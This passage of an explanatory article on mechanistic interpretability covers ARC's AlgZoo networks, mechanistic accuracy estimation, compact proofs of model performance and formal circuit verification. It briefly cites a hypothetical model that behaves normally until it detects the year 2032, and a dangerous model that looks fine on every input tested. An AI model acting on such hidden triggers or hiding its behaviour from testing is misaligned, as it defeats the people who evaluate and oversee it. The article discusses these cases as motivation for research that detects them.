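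Some of the other differences among the 24 interpretations are just as superficial. For example, one neuron in the next layer can be labelled with either of two gates that would give different results only if the previous layer indicated at the same time that both inputs were 1 and that neither was. No real input produces that combination, although an intervention could force it.

The total of 45,500 for the original network therefore probably overstates the number of truly different explanations. But changing the level of detail doesn't remove all the alternatives. In the second network, either of two neurons can serve as "at least one input is 1", and a complete account would have to cover how the network uses both.

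The same question remains open for language models. Makou and colleagues distinguish between a search that gives unstable results, several minimal circuits that work equally well, and a model that has independent routes to the same answer. They have direct evidence for the first two. They say that testing for independent routes would require ablating several of the alternative circuits in the same model.

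## A 432-parameter network that is still not fully understood

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, do not yet have a complete explanation of one of their networks, which has 432 parameters. The network belongs to ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of recurrent networks and transformers that each perform a simple algorithmic task and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

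ARC has spent by far the most time on the recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A network of this kind has $d$ hidden neurons and reads $n$ real numbers, $x_0$ to $x_{n-1}$, one at a time:

$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh}h_n$$

The network outputs one logit for each position, and its answer is the position with the largest logit. The matrices $W^{hi}$, $W^{hh}$ and $W^{oh}$ have $d$, $d^2$ and $nd$ entries, so a network with 16 neurons and ten input numbers has 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 parameters. Because the inputs can be any real numbers, the hidden states need not form the clusters or lattices that MIPS relied on to extract code.

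### What ARC counts as an explanation

For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which deduces a figure such as accuracy from the network's structure. Sampling instead runs the network on random inputs and assumes that it performs similarly on the rest. A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network chooses between ten positions, one could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at the weights.

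ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a function whose known structure suggests an average output of 0. If the function takes a 20-bit input and returns 1 on 100 random inputs, sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 inputs it had checked, out of 1,048,576, and estimate about 0.0001. It could answer 1 only with an explanation of why the function always returns 1. ARC doesn't want the estimator to assume that a model behaves the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones, because a dangerous model might behave well on every input anyone tries.

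ARC used to call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Such an argument typically treats events as independent unless there is a known reason not to. If three conditions each hold on one input in a million and have no known link, all three should hold together on one in $10^{18}$. Checking this directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, while estimating the three rates separately takes about three million. Unlike a proof, the argument can turn out to be wrong, and the estimate would change if a link between the conditions were found.

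The more practical of ARC's two tests for mechanistic estimates compares their mean squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications. A thousand runs take about 2.9 million and typically give the network's accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method has to do at least as well with the same number of multiplications.

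The other is surprise accounting, which measures explanations in bits. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit, and a coincidence with a chance of 1 in $2^{11}$ adds 11. The total includes the surprise of every check in the explanation, plus any surprise that remains about the network's performance given the explanation. ARC defines full understanding as a mechanistic estimate with no more bits of total surprise than the bits of optimisation that selected the network. Selecting one weight setting in $2^{40}$, for example, takes 40 bits of optimisation. An explanation with much more surprise than this limit contains an apparent coincidence that probably has a reason.

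### Ten parameters

The smallest network ARC describes has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. Call the activations of its two neurons $u$ and $v$, so that the hidden state is $h = (u, v)$. On reading a number $x$, the network updates them to

$$u' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - u + v), \qquad v' = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + u - v)$$

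After both numbers, the logit for position 0 is $u - v$ and the logit for position 1 is $v - u$.

On the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), it computes:

| Inputs | $h_1$ | Totals before the last ReLU | $h_2$ | Logits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | Position 0 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | Position 1 |

For any inputs, the totals before the last ReLU are $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$, and the logits have the same values. The larger logit therefore always marks the smaller number.

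The trained network is a distorted version of this one. Rescaling its neurons, which leaves its function unchanged, turns the input weights into 1 and −1. The other weights then have the same signs as in the hand-built version but different sizes. Let $\Delta$ be the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. The answer is right if $\Delta$ is positive when $x_0 > x_1$ and negative when $x_1 > x_0$. Since the network has only ReLUs and no biases, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge

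$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1, \qquad a_0, a_1 > 0$$

In four of the six wedges, only one neuron is active at the last step. Each of these four lies on one side of the line $x_0 = x_1$, and comparing $a_0$ with $a_1$ shows that $\Delta$ has the right sign throughout. The line crosses the other two wedges, where the sign is right everywhere only if $a_0 = a_1$. In the trained network, $a_0$ and $a_1$ differ by about 1 part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

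All the errors therefore lie in two thin slivers between the line $x_0 = x_1$ and the line $a_0x_0 = a_1x_1$. Changing the slope of a 45-degree line by 1/2,048 turns it by about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the slivers together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of $2\pi$. ARC tests the networks on independent inputs from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. The predicted error rate is therefore

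$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to reach similar precision.

The surprise comes from these checks:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four entries of $W^{hh}$ is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
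| Which of $a_0$ and $a_1$ is larger in each of the four wedges with one active neuron | 4 |
| Near-equality of $a_0$ and $a_1$ in the two wedges that straddle the line | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The total could probably be 36. When only one neuron is active at the last step, the ratio of $a_0$ to $a_1$ is the size of one entry of $W^{hh}$, so checking whether it exceeds 1 already shows which coefficient is larger.

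ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that selected the network, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. But ARC does not measure that amount separately, so the claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement.

### Thirty-two parameters

The network with four neurons and three numbers has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every linear region is no longer an adequate explanation by ARC's standard, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For long sequences, the surprise of checking them all would far exceed the number of bits in the weights.

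ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to replace several similar calculations with one. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. Both are roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller network. The analysis also led to a hand-built network with 99.99% accuracy.

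### Sixteen neurons and ten numbers

The 432-parameter network is right on 95.3% of inputs. Its 16 neurons can each be on or off at each of ten steps, so checking the combinations one by one is impractical. ARC's researchers looked for features in the hidden state instead.

After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. If their activations are $u$ and $v$, and the network reads the number $x$, the new activations are approximately

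$$u' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v), \qquad v' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-u-v)$$

Write $m$ for $u + v$. Activations are never negative, so $u' = m$. Subtracting $m$ from $x$ and replacing a negative result with zero gives $v' = \max(x, m) - m$. The new sum is therefore

$$u' + v' = \max(x, m)$$

The sum starts at 0 and rises whenever a larger number arrives, so the two neurons together hold the running maximum, or 0 if every number so far is negative. Neuron 2 holds the maximum from before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest number raised it.

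Three more neurons use these values. If $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the activations of neurons 6, 7 and 1, then approximately

$$p' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u-x), \qquad q' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-x), \qquad r' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v+p-q-x)$$

Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of the running maximum. Neuron 6 does the same for a maximum that leaves out the number just before the latest, because $u$ is one step behind. Neuron 1 leaves out the number two places before the latest. After $t$ numbers, its activation is approximately

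$$\max(0, x_0, \dots, x_{t-4}, x_{t-2}, x_{t-1}) - x_{t-1}$$

On the sequence 2, 5, 3, 4, the formulas give:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the end, neuron 7 has a value of 1 because the largest number, 5, is one more than the latest number, 4. Neuron 1 leaves out the 5 and has a value of 0, so no other number exceeds 4, and 4 must be the second-largest. ARC calls these leave-one-out maximum features. They suit the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

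ARC's researchers extended this idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and reaches 99% accuracy. This result shows that the method can solve the task, but not that the trained network uses it throughout. The hand-built network needs 22 neurons, six more than the trained one.

Much of the trained network is still unexplained. The five neurons above were fairly easy to read because most of their incoming weights are near zero, but most of the other 11 have denser connections. ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network. The formulas are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how their errors, which matter more for more complex neurons, affect the answers. As a result, nobody has derived the network's 95.3% accuracy from its weights, and a method that is right 99% of the time can't explain why this network gets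 nearly one input in twenty wrong.

### Attempts at the challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with an error as small as random sampling achieves using the same amount of computation. Because a method could get one network right by luck, ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions of the network. ARC would consider success on this network a major research breakthrough.

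Keane, who posted his results on the forum LessWrong, found that the network gets every answer right when all the inputs except the largest two are set to zero. This suggests that the other eight numbers cause its mistakes. Almost every ablation hurt its accuracy badly, so the five neurons that ARC explained are far from the whole mechanism. Keane also found that linear maps give the final hidden state once one knows which neurons are active at each step. This is progress in understanding how the network works, but it does not provide an estimate of the network's accuracy.

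ARC's later statements suggest that the problem is still open. When ARC announced a contest on random networks later in 2026, it said that producing good estimates for trained networks is challenging "even for tiny models". An ARC researcher writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves finding structure in weights and using it to improve estimates.

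### The matching sampling principle

The challenge is one case of the matching sampling principle, a broader conjecture that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator $G$ that does at least as well as sampling if given a suitable explanation $\pi$ of the particular network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights $\theta$. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator can take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.

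Without a further condition, $\pi$ could simply state the right answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. The estimator has to give the network's average output over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$, so it must be ready for many different questions:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

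The left-hand side is the estimator's average squared error. The right-hand side is the error expected from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. ARC also proposes a more practical version, in which an algorithm that monitors the network's training builds the explanation, using about as much compute as the training itself.

ARC first tested the principle on random problems, which have no learned structure to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) reports that its methods are competitive with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

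The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the average output of a particular random-weight MLP without running it on any input. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and 4 and receives two independent standard normal inputs. The weighted sum of its inputs is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, so the neuron's average output is $5/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 1.99$.

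In later layers, the totals are correlated and no longer exactly normal. Wu and colleagues track this with cumulants, a family of statistics that starts with means and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm updates the cumulants layer by layer up to a chosen order and omits the rest.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error $\varepsilon$, this takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ in a network with $n$ neurons per layer, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked with ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer and the same number of operations, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth with four.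 With eight layers, tracking fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The current code also often takes longer to run than sampling.

The method does particularly well on rare events. Using about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take, it had an error under 30% on events 100 times too rare for that many samples to detect reliably.

This does not solve the 432-parameter network, which is trained and recurrent. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that specific higher-order departures from a normal distribution can become much more important during training, so the estimator would need extra information about which ones to track. Recurrent networks are also unsolved, even with random weights. ARC expects them to be much harder than random MLPs because they reuse the same weights at every step, which makes interesting structure more likely to arise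 by chance.

Depth is a problem even for random MLPs. ARC's contest invited entrants to improve on its algorithms by any means, including sampling, though ARC expected the best methods to use no sampling. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey by one of the contestants, found that sampling-based methods did best among the published entries. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. Another entrant reports in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that plain sampling beat their analytic estimator by a factor of 4.4.

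These results count against ARC's expectation, at least for deep networks and current methods. However, the highest-ranked entrants had not published their methods. Some of the best published entries also analyzed the weights to decide where to sample, so knowledge of the structure still helped. A second phase, with wider and shallower networks, closes on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

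### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

ARC released AlgZoo in response to a debate about what interpretability research should aim for. The ambitious side wants to reverse-engineer networks completely or almost completely. In late 2025, Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the modular addition analysis, and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers start from concrete safety problems and judge methods by measurable progress on them, even if much of the network remains unexplained.

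ARC mainly criticises the ambitious side, arguing that these researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormously complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so ARC considers understanding these small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. This argument is convincing if the goal is full understanding, but it has little force against the pragmatic side, which doesn't need a complete explanation. For example, the verbal descriptions of activations in Claude Haiku 3.5 helped an investigator find a hidden cause of the model's behaviour, even though many of their details were unreliable.

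Because specialists have not fully explained a network with 432 parameters, a pragmatist could argue that complete explanations of language models will not arrive in time to be useful. ARC concludes instead that the field should practise on networks of this size until they become easy to explain. The difficulty alone does not establish either conclusion, because hand analysis may be the wrong tool for this network. ARC regards its own hand analysis as a warm-up and wants an algorithm that finds explanations automatically.

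ARC also does not expect people to understand the results. An explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an estimator can use it. ARC therefore calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director says that good explanations very likely exist for what neural networks do, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks. The director estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

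### Is an accuracy estimate the right test?

Trying to derive the 432-parameter network's 95.3% accuracy shows that some neurons are still unexplained and that approximation errors were neglected. If ARC had not asked for an accuracy estimate, the five readable neurons and the hand-built network with 99% accuracy could easily have passed for an explanation.

But an estimate can be correct without describing a learned algorithm. Wu and colleagues' method beats sampling on networks with random weights. It shows how the weights transform a distribution of inputs, but these networks have learned no algorithm to recover. A single average also omits a lot. The clock and the pizza algorithms both add numbers with perfect accuracy, so estimating that accuracy correctly would not show which one a network uses. Requiring answers to many random questions makes the test harder, but the answers could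 still come from an explanation that nobody can read.

The choice of inputs matters too. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An accurate estimate of its average behaviour on this year's inputs would not reveal the problem. The estimate would have to target inputs from 2032, or rare failures. ARC is interested in mechanistic estimates largely because they might work in such cases when sampling can't.

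The test can also make an explanation look worse than it is. Sampling needs only a thousand runs of the 432-parameter network to estimate its average accuracy to within about a percentage point. An explanation could identify every step of the algorithm correctly and still take more computation than that to produce an accuracy figure. Surprise accounting avoids this problem because it does not depend on computing time, but it requires knowing how much optimisation went into selecting the network, which is difficult to measure for a network produced by ordinary training.

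The test also depends on what counts as mechanistic, which ARC has not formally defined. Its working rule is never to assume that the unseen behaviour of the network, or of any part of it, resembles the behaviour already seen. The rule still allows other assumptions, such as independence, which can be wrong. A worst-case proof makes no such assumptions, but it gives only a lower bound on the accuracy, which may be far below the true figure.

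## Turning an explanation into a proof: finding the largest number

A proof has to allow for the worst case, unlike the average-case estimates that ARC works on, but it gives a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove such bounds in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their main example is a network that picks the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Its accuracy is the share of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs that it gets right.

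The proof combines a computer program with a mathematical argument. The program, or verifier, takes in a network's weights $\theta$ and returns a number $V(\theta)$. The argument shows that

$$V(\theta) \le \text{accuracy}(\theta) \quad \text{for every possible } \theta$$

The explanation determines which shortcuts the verifier takes. If the explanation doesn't fit a particular network, the bound will be low but still valid.

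Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its tightness (the bound divided by the true accuracy) and its length (approximated by the computation the verifier needs). A verifier that always returns 0 is fast but useless. One that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high bound with little computation.

The verifier assumes that the unexplained parts of the network take the most damaging values possible, which ordinary ablation does not. VPD's adversary also searches for damaging values, but it can miss the worst ones, which a proof has to cover.

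### How the transformer finds the largest number

The network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. It gives its answer at the last position, where the logits are the sum of what the head copies from the four positions and a direct contribution from the last number.

The head attends more to larger numbers. Its attention score rises by about 1.236 on average when a number increases by 1, whatever the last number in the input is, so each number gets about $e^{1.236} \approx 3.4$ times as much weight as the number one below it. For the input 12, 10, 9, 11, the weights are about 71%, 6%, 2% and 21%. The head then raises the logit of every number it attends to, in proportion to the weight. If all the attention were on one number, that number's logit would be about 21.7 higher than the others on average, so here the logit for 12 is higher than the logit for 11 by roughly (0.71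 − 0.21) × 21.7 ≈ 11.

The input 12, 11, 11, 11 is harder. The 12 gets 53% of the attention and the three 11s together get 47%, so the lead shrinks to about 1.5. The direct contribution, whose entries are about 2.5 in size, could reverse it. Such cases are rare, and the 151 networks that Gross and colleagues trained from different random seeds averaged 99.92% accuracy.

The weights support this account. The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. If only the size of the attended number mattered, all the rows would be the same and the table would have rank one. In the trained networks, the strongest rank-one pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. The copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 inputs consist entirely of such numbers.

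### From 16 million inputs to a few thousand cases

The verifier can avoid running most inputs because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the right answer is $m$ and a rival answer is $r$. Leaving aside the small effects of position, the network prefers $m$ if

$$\sum_i e^{s_i}(d_i + q) > 0$$

Here $s_i$ is the attention score of position $i$, $d_i$ is how much copying from that position favours $m$ over $r$, and $q$ is how much the direct contribution favours $m$ over $r$. Dividing by the sum of the $e^{s_i}$ would give the actual difference in logits but not change the sign.

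The sum for the input 50, 30, 40, 20 is exactly halfway between the sums for 50, 30, 30, 20 and 50, 40, 40, 20, because the last number is the same in all three. If the network gets the two simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right. The verifier therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, and the verifier assumes the least favourable order for each. This proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. The figure is below the true accuracy because the verifier counts an input as wrong if any of its simpler inputs fails.

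Gross and colleagues shorten the proof further by looping over the 4,096 pairs of numbers instead of combinations of three. Their verifier treats all numbers well below the maximum alike, using the worst case for them. It also finds the most harmful direct contribution that any last number can make and uses it for every input.

Combining worst cases in this way can make the bound much looser than necessary. Suppose a total has two parts that both depend on a number $y$. The left part is 0 when $y = 1$ and 10 when $y = 2$. The right part is 10 when $y = 1$ and 0 when $y = 2$, plus or minus 1 depending on another number $z$. The true minimum is 9, but adding the separate minimums gives 0 + (−1) = −1. To fix this, Gross and colleagues move the right part's average for each $y$ into the left part. The left part is then always 10 and the right part is at least −1, so the sum of the minimums is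 9.

The table gives averages over all 151 networks:

| Proof | Estimated operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with a low-rank approximation of the attention scores | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
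| Two at a time, with the cheapest treatment of attention and the direct contribution | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 28.3% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the proof that takes three numbers at a time, and 100 variants of the shorter proofs. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. Using only the fact that attention averages its inputs reduces the work by a factor of about four million and loosens the bound by less than five percentage points. The proofs that reduce the work by another factor of 16 loosen the bound by at least 25 points, even though they use the whole explanation.

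The unexplained dimensions count how many numbers are still needed to determine the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. Gross and colleagues found that proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter, which they take as a sign that compact proofs require understanding. The difference between brute force and the other proofs is enormous, but the pattern disappears among the shorter proofs in the table.

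### What a tight bound shows

If bounds measure the quality of an explanation, then proofs of the same length should give tighter bounds for networks that fit the explanation better. Gross and colleagues tested this with the proofs that treat the attention scores as a rank-one table. Bounds were tighter for networks whose strongest pattern was larger relative to the next strongest. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the ratio between the two accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. This is moderate evidence, and it covers only one way in which the explanation can be inaccurate.

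The bound guarantees behaviour only on the stated distribution of inputs. A proven accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 787,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, and someone who used only those inputs would have no guarantee.

The bound also doesn't show that the explanation is unique or readable. Running the XOR network on its four inputs proves that the network is always right but doesn't help anyone choose between its thousands of explanations. A shorter proof has to use some structure in the weights, but that structure could be a numerical regularity that means nothing to a reader. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

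### The dispute over group operations

Proofs have been more informative where researchers disagreed about an algorithm. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine two permutations, which are rearrangements of a list of items. Given two permutations $x$ and $y$ of five items, the network has to predict which of the 120 possible permutations has the same effect as applying $y$ and then $x$. Permutations form a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo, and so does modular addition.

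Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix for every possible answer. Stander and colleagues described a different algorithm in the same kind of network, which sorts permutations into classes called cosets. For example, one coset contains all the permutations that move item 2 to place 4. Each neuron detects when the combined permutation is outside a particular coset, and then raises the scores of the answers outside that coset.

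Wu and colleagues found structure that connects them. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed move a small set of vectors onto one another. For four items, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation of the items rotates or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places. For five items, the simplest version has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. If $\rho(x)$ is the matrix for permutation $x$, the score for an answer $z$ is a sum over all pairs of corners $b$ and $b'$:

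$$-\sum_{b,b'} b^{T}\rho(z)b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^{T}\rho(x)a - a^{T}\rho(y)b'\big]$$

The vector $a$ is a fixed direction, and each corner has a height along it. Each pair of corners $b$ and $b'$ has its own neuron, which takes the height of the corner that $x$ moves to $b$ and subtracts the height of the corner to which $y$ moves $b'$. If the two are the same corner, then $y$ followed by $x$ moves $b'$ to $b$, and the difference is zero. If the difference is positive, the neuron is active and lowers the score of every answer that moves $b'$ to $b$. With corners of length 1, an activation of 2 lowers those scores by 2 and raises the others by 0.5. No neuron lowers the right answer's score, but at least one neuron lowers each wrong answer's score, provided that the corners all have different heights.

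The account also explains why networks learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another family of the same size, a pattern that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The more common family can work with five corners, which requires 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten corners and so at least 10² = 100 neurons.

To turn this into a proof, Wu and colleagues give the verifier the explanation as a separate input, a list of which matrices and corners each neuron uses. The verifier cannot assume the list is correct. It builds an idealised network from the list and calculates the margin by which the right answer wins in that network. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. If the margin is 5 and the difference between the networks can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If the bound is 6 instead, the verifier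 does not count the answer as proven, even though the real network may still be right.

The idealised network treats all 120² = 14,400 pairs of permutations alike, so the verifier can find the network's margin by running it on just one pair. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force, and the difference grows with the size of the group.

Wu and colleagues applied the verifier to 100 trained networks and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. For about half of the networks, the bound was 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks differed from the explanation. In some, the direction $a$ was not the same for every neuron, and in others the neurons for certain pairs of corners were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7%.

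A verifier based on cosets proved nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues also obtained no useful bound from the explanation by Chughtai and colleagues, which does not say how the ReLU neurons multiply the matrices. Even so, the individual neurons in all the networks had the properties that both groups reported. The two explanations described the same weights incompletely, and they conflicted mainly because each group had filled in the missing steps differently.

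Stander and colleagues had supported their coset explanation with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network to which that explanation could not apply, and the results pointed in the same direction. So in this case the interventions could not distinguish the right explanation from a wrong one. The proof could at least identify networks for which the new explanation was nearly sufficient.

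However, a bound of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation, because the person who translates the explanation into a verifier may do so too cautiously. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to choose between explanations because they take into account several virtues of a good explanation, including accuracy and simplicity. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs, so this assessment is not independent.

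### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is the accumulation of small unexplained errors. Suppose 1,000 parts of a network each add an error of 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. A proof that cannot rule out that all the errors have the same sign has to allow for a total of 10, which may be more than the right answer's lead over the next-highest logit.

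Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single layer. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and a rank-one table approximates it with little error. Approximating each matrix separately takes less computation, but the worst-case error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases.

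The problem gets worse with depth, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows. The paper tries to remove another obstacle, which is that a person has to write a new proof for every network and task. It builds the proof from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary in which one list of features describes the activations at many layers. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error in the description of layer $l$, then

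$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and $\tau_l$ is the new error at that layer. With $K_l = 3$ and $\tau_l = 0.1$ throughout, and no error at the start, the bound on the error is 0.1 after one layer, 4.0 after four and about 2,950 after ten.

Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, and the neuron's nonlinear response depends on their combination. The simplest version of the proof keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron. In a 33-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature made up 30% of the features' total contribution to an average neuron. A training penalty raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In a middle layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63% of its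 performance when only the strongest feature at each neuron remained, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder.

These changes should make proofs easier, but the paper obtains informative bounds only within single MLP layers. For the whole model, the errors are still too large for a useful proof.

### Circuits with guarantees

Proofs can also cover the agreement between a circuit and the network it comes from. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use existing software that can prove limits on a network's output for every input in a region. They combine the full network $G$ and a candidate circuit $C$ into one larger network that feeds both the same input. The software then tries to prove that

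$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

for every image $z$ within a small distance of some chosen images. The search starts with the whole network and considers each part in turn, removing it if the software can prove that the limit still holds.

They compared this with the usual method, which checks the same limit on sampled images only. The table shows the share of circuits that stayed within the limit throughout the region:

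| Images | Robust circuits, sampling | Robust circuits, proof | Average parts, sampling / proof | Average time, sampling / proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.2 s / 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.3 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

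The proven circuits are only slightly larger, so the usual method evidently leaves out a few parts that matter for inputs just outside its samples. But getting the guarantee takes thousands of times more computation, and the software cannot yet handle the most advanced models.

In these tests, Hadad and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to zero. Because a circuit may depend on this choice, they also used a version in which the circuit has to work for any values that the missing parts could take on images in the region. All the circuits found by proof passed this version, compared with between 33% and 63% of those found with zero or mean ablation.

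This guarantee is narrower than that of Gross and colleagues in that it covers only small neighbourhoods of particular images, not all inputs. It also concerns only outputs, so a circuit could satisfy it without using its parts as the full network does.

Hadad and colleagues also show that minimality has several meanings. In one example, a network takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines the outputs of six parts with exclusive or, written $\oplus$. One part outputs $x_2$, two output $x_1$, two output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the last always outputs 0. Identical outputs cancel in pairs, so the network outputs $x_2$.

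A circuit made of the $x_2$ part and both $x_1$ parts is correct, and removing any single part makes it incorrect. But removing both $x_1$ parts leaves a correct circuit with one part. A different circuit, $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2)$, has two parts and contains no smaller correct circuit, although a smaller one exists elsewhere in the network. So proving that nothing can be removed from a circuit does not show that the circuit is the smallest or the only correct one.

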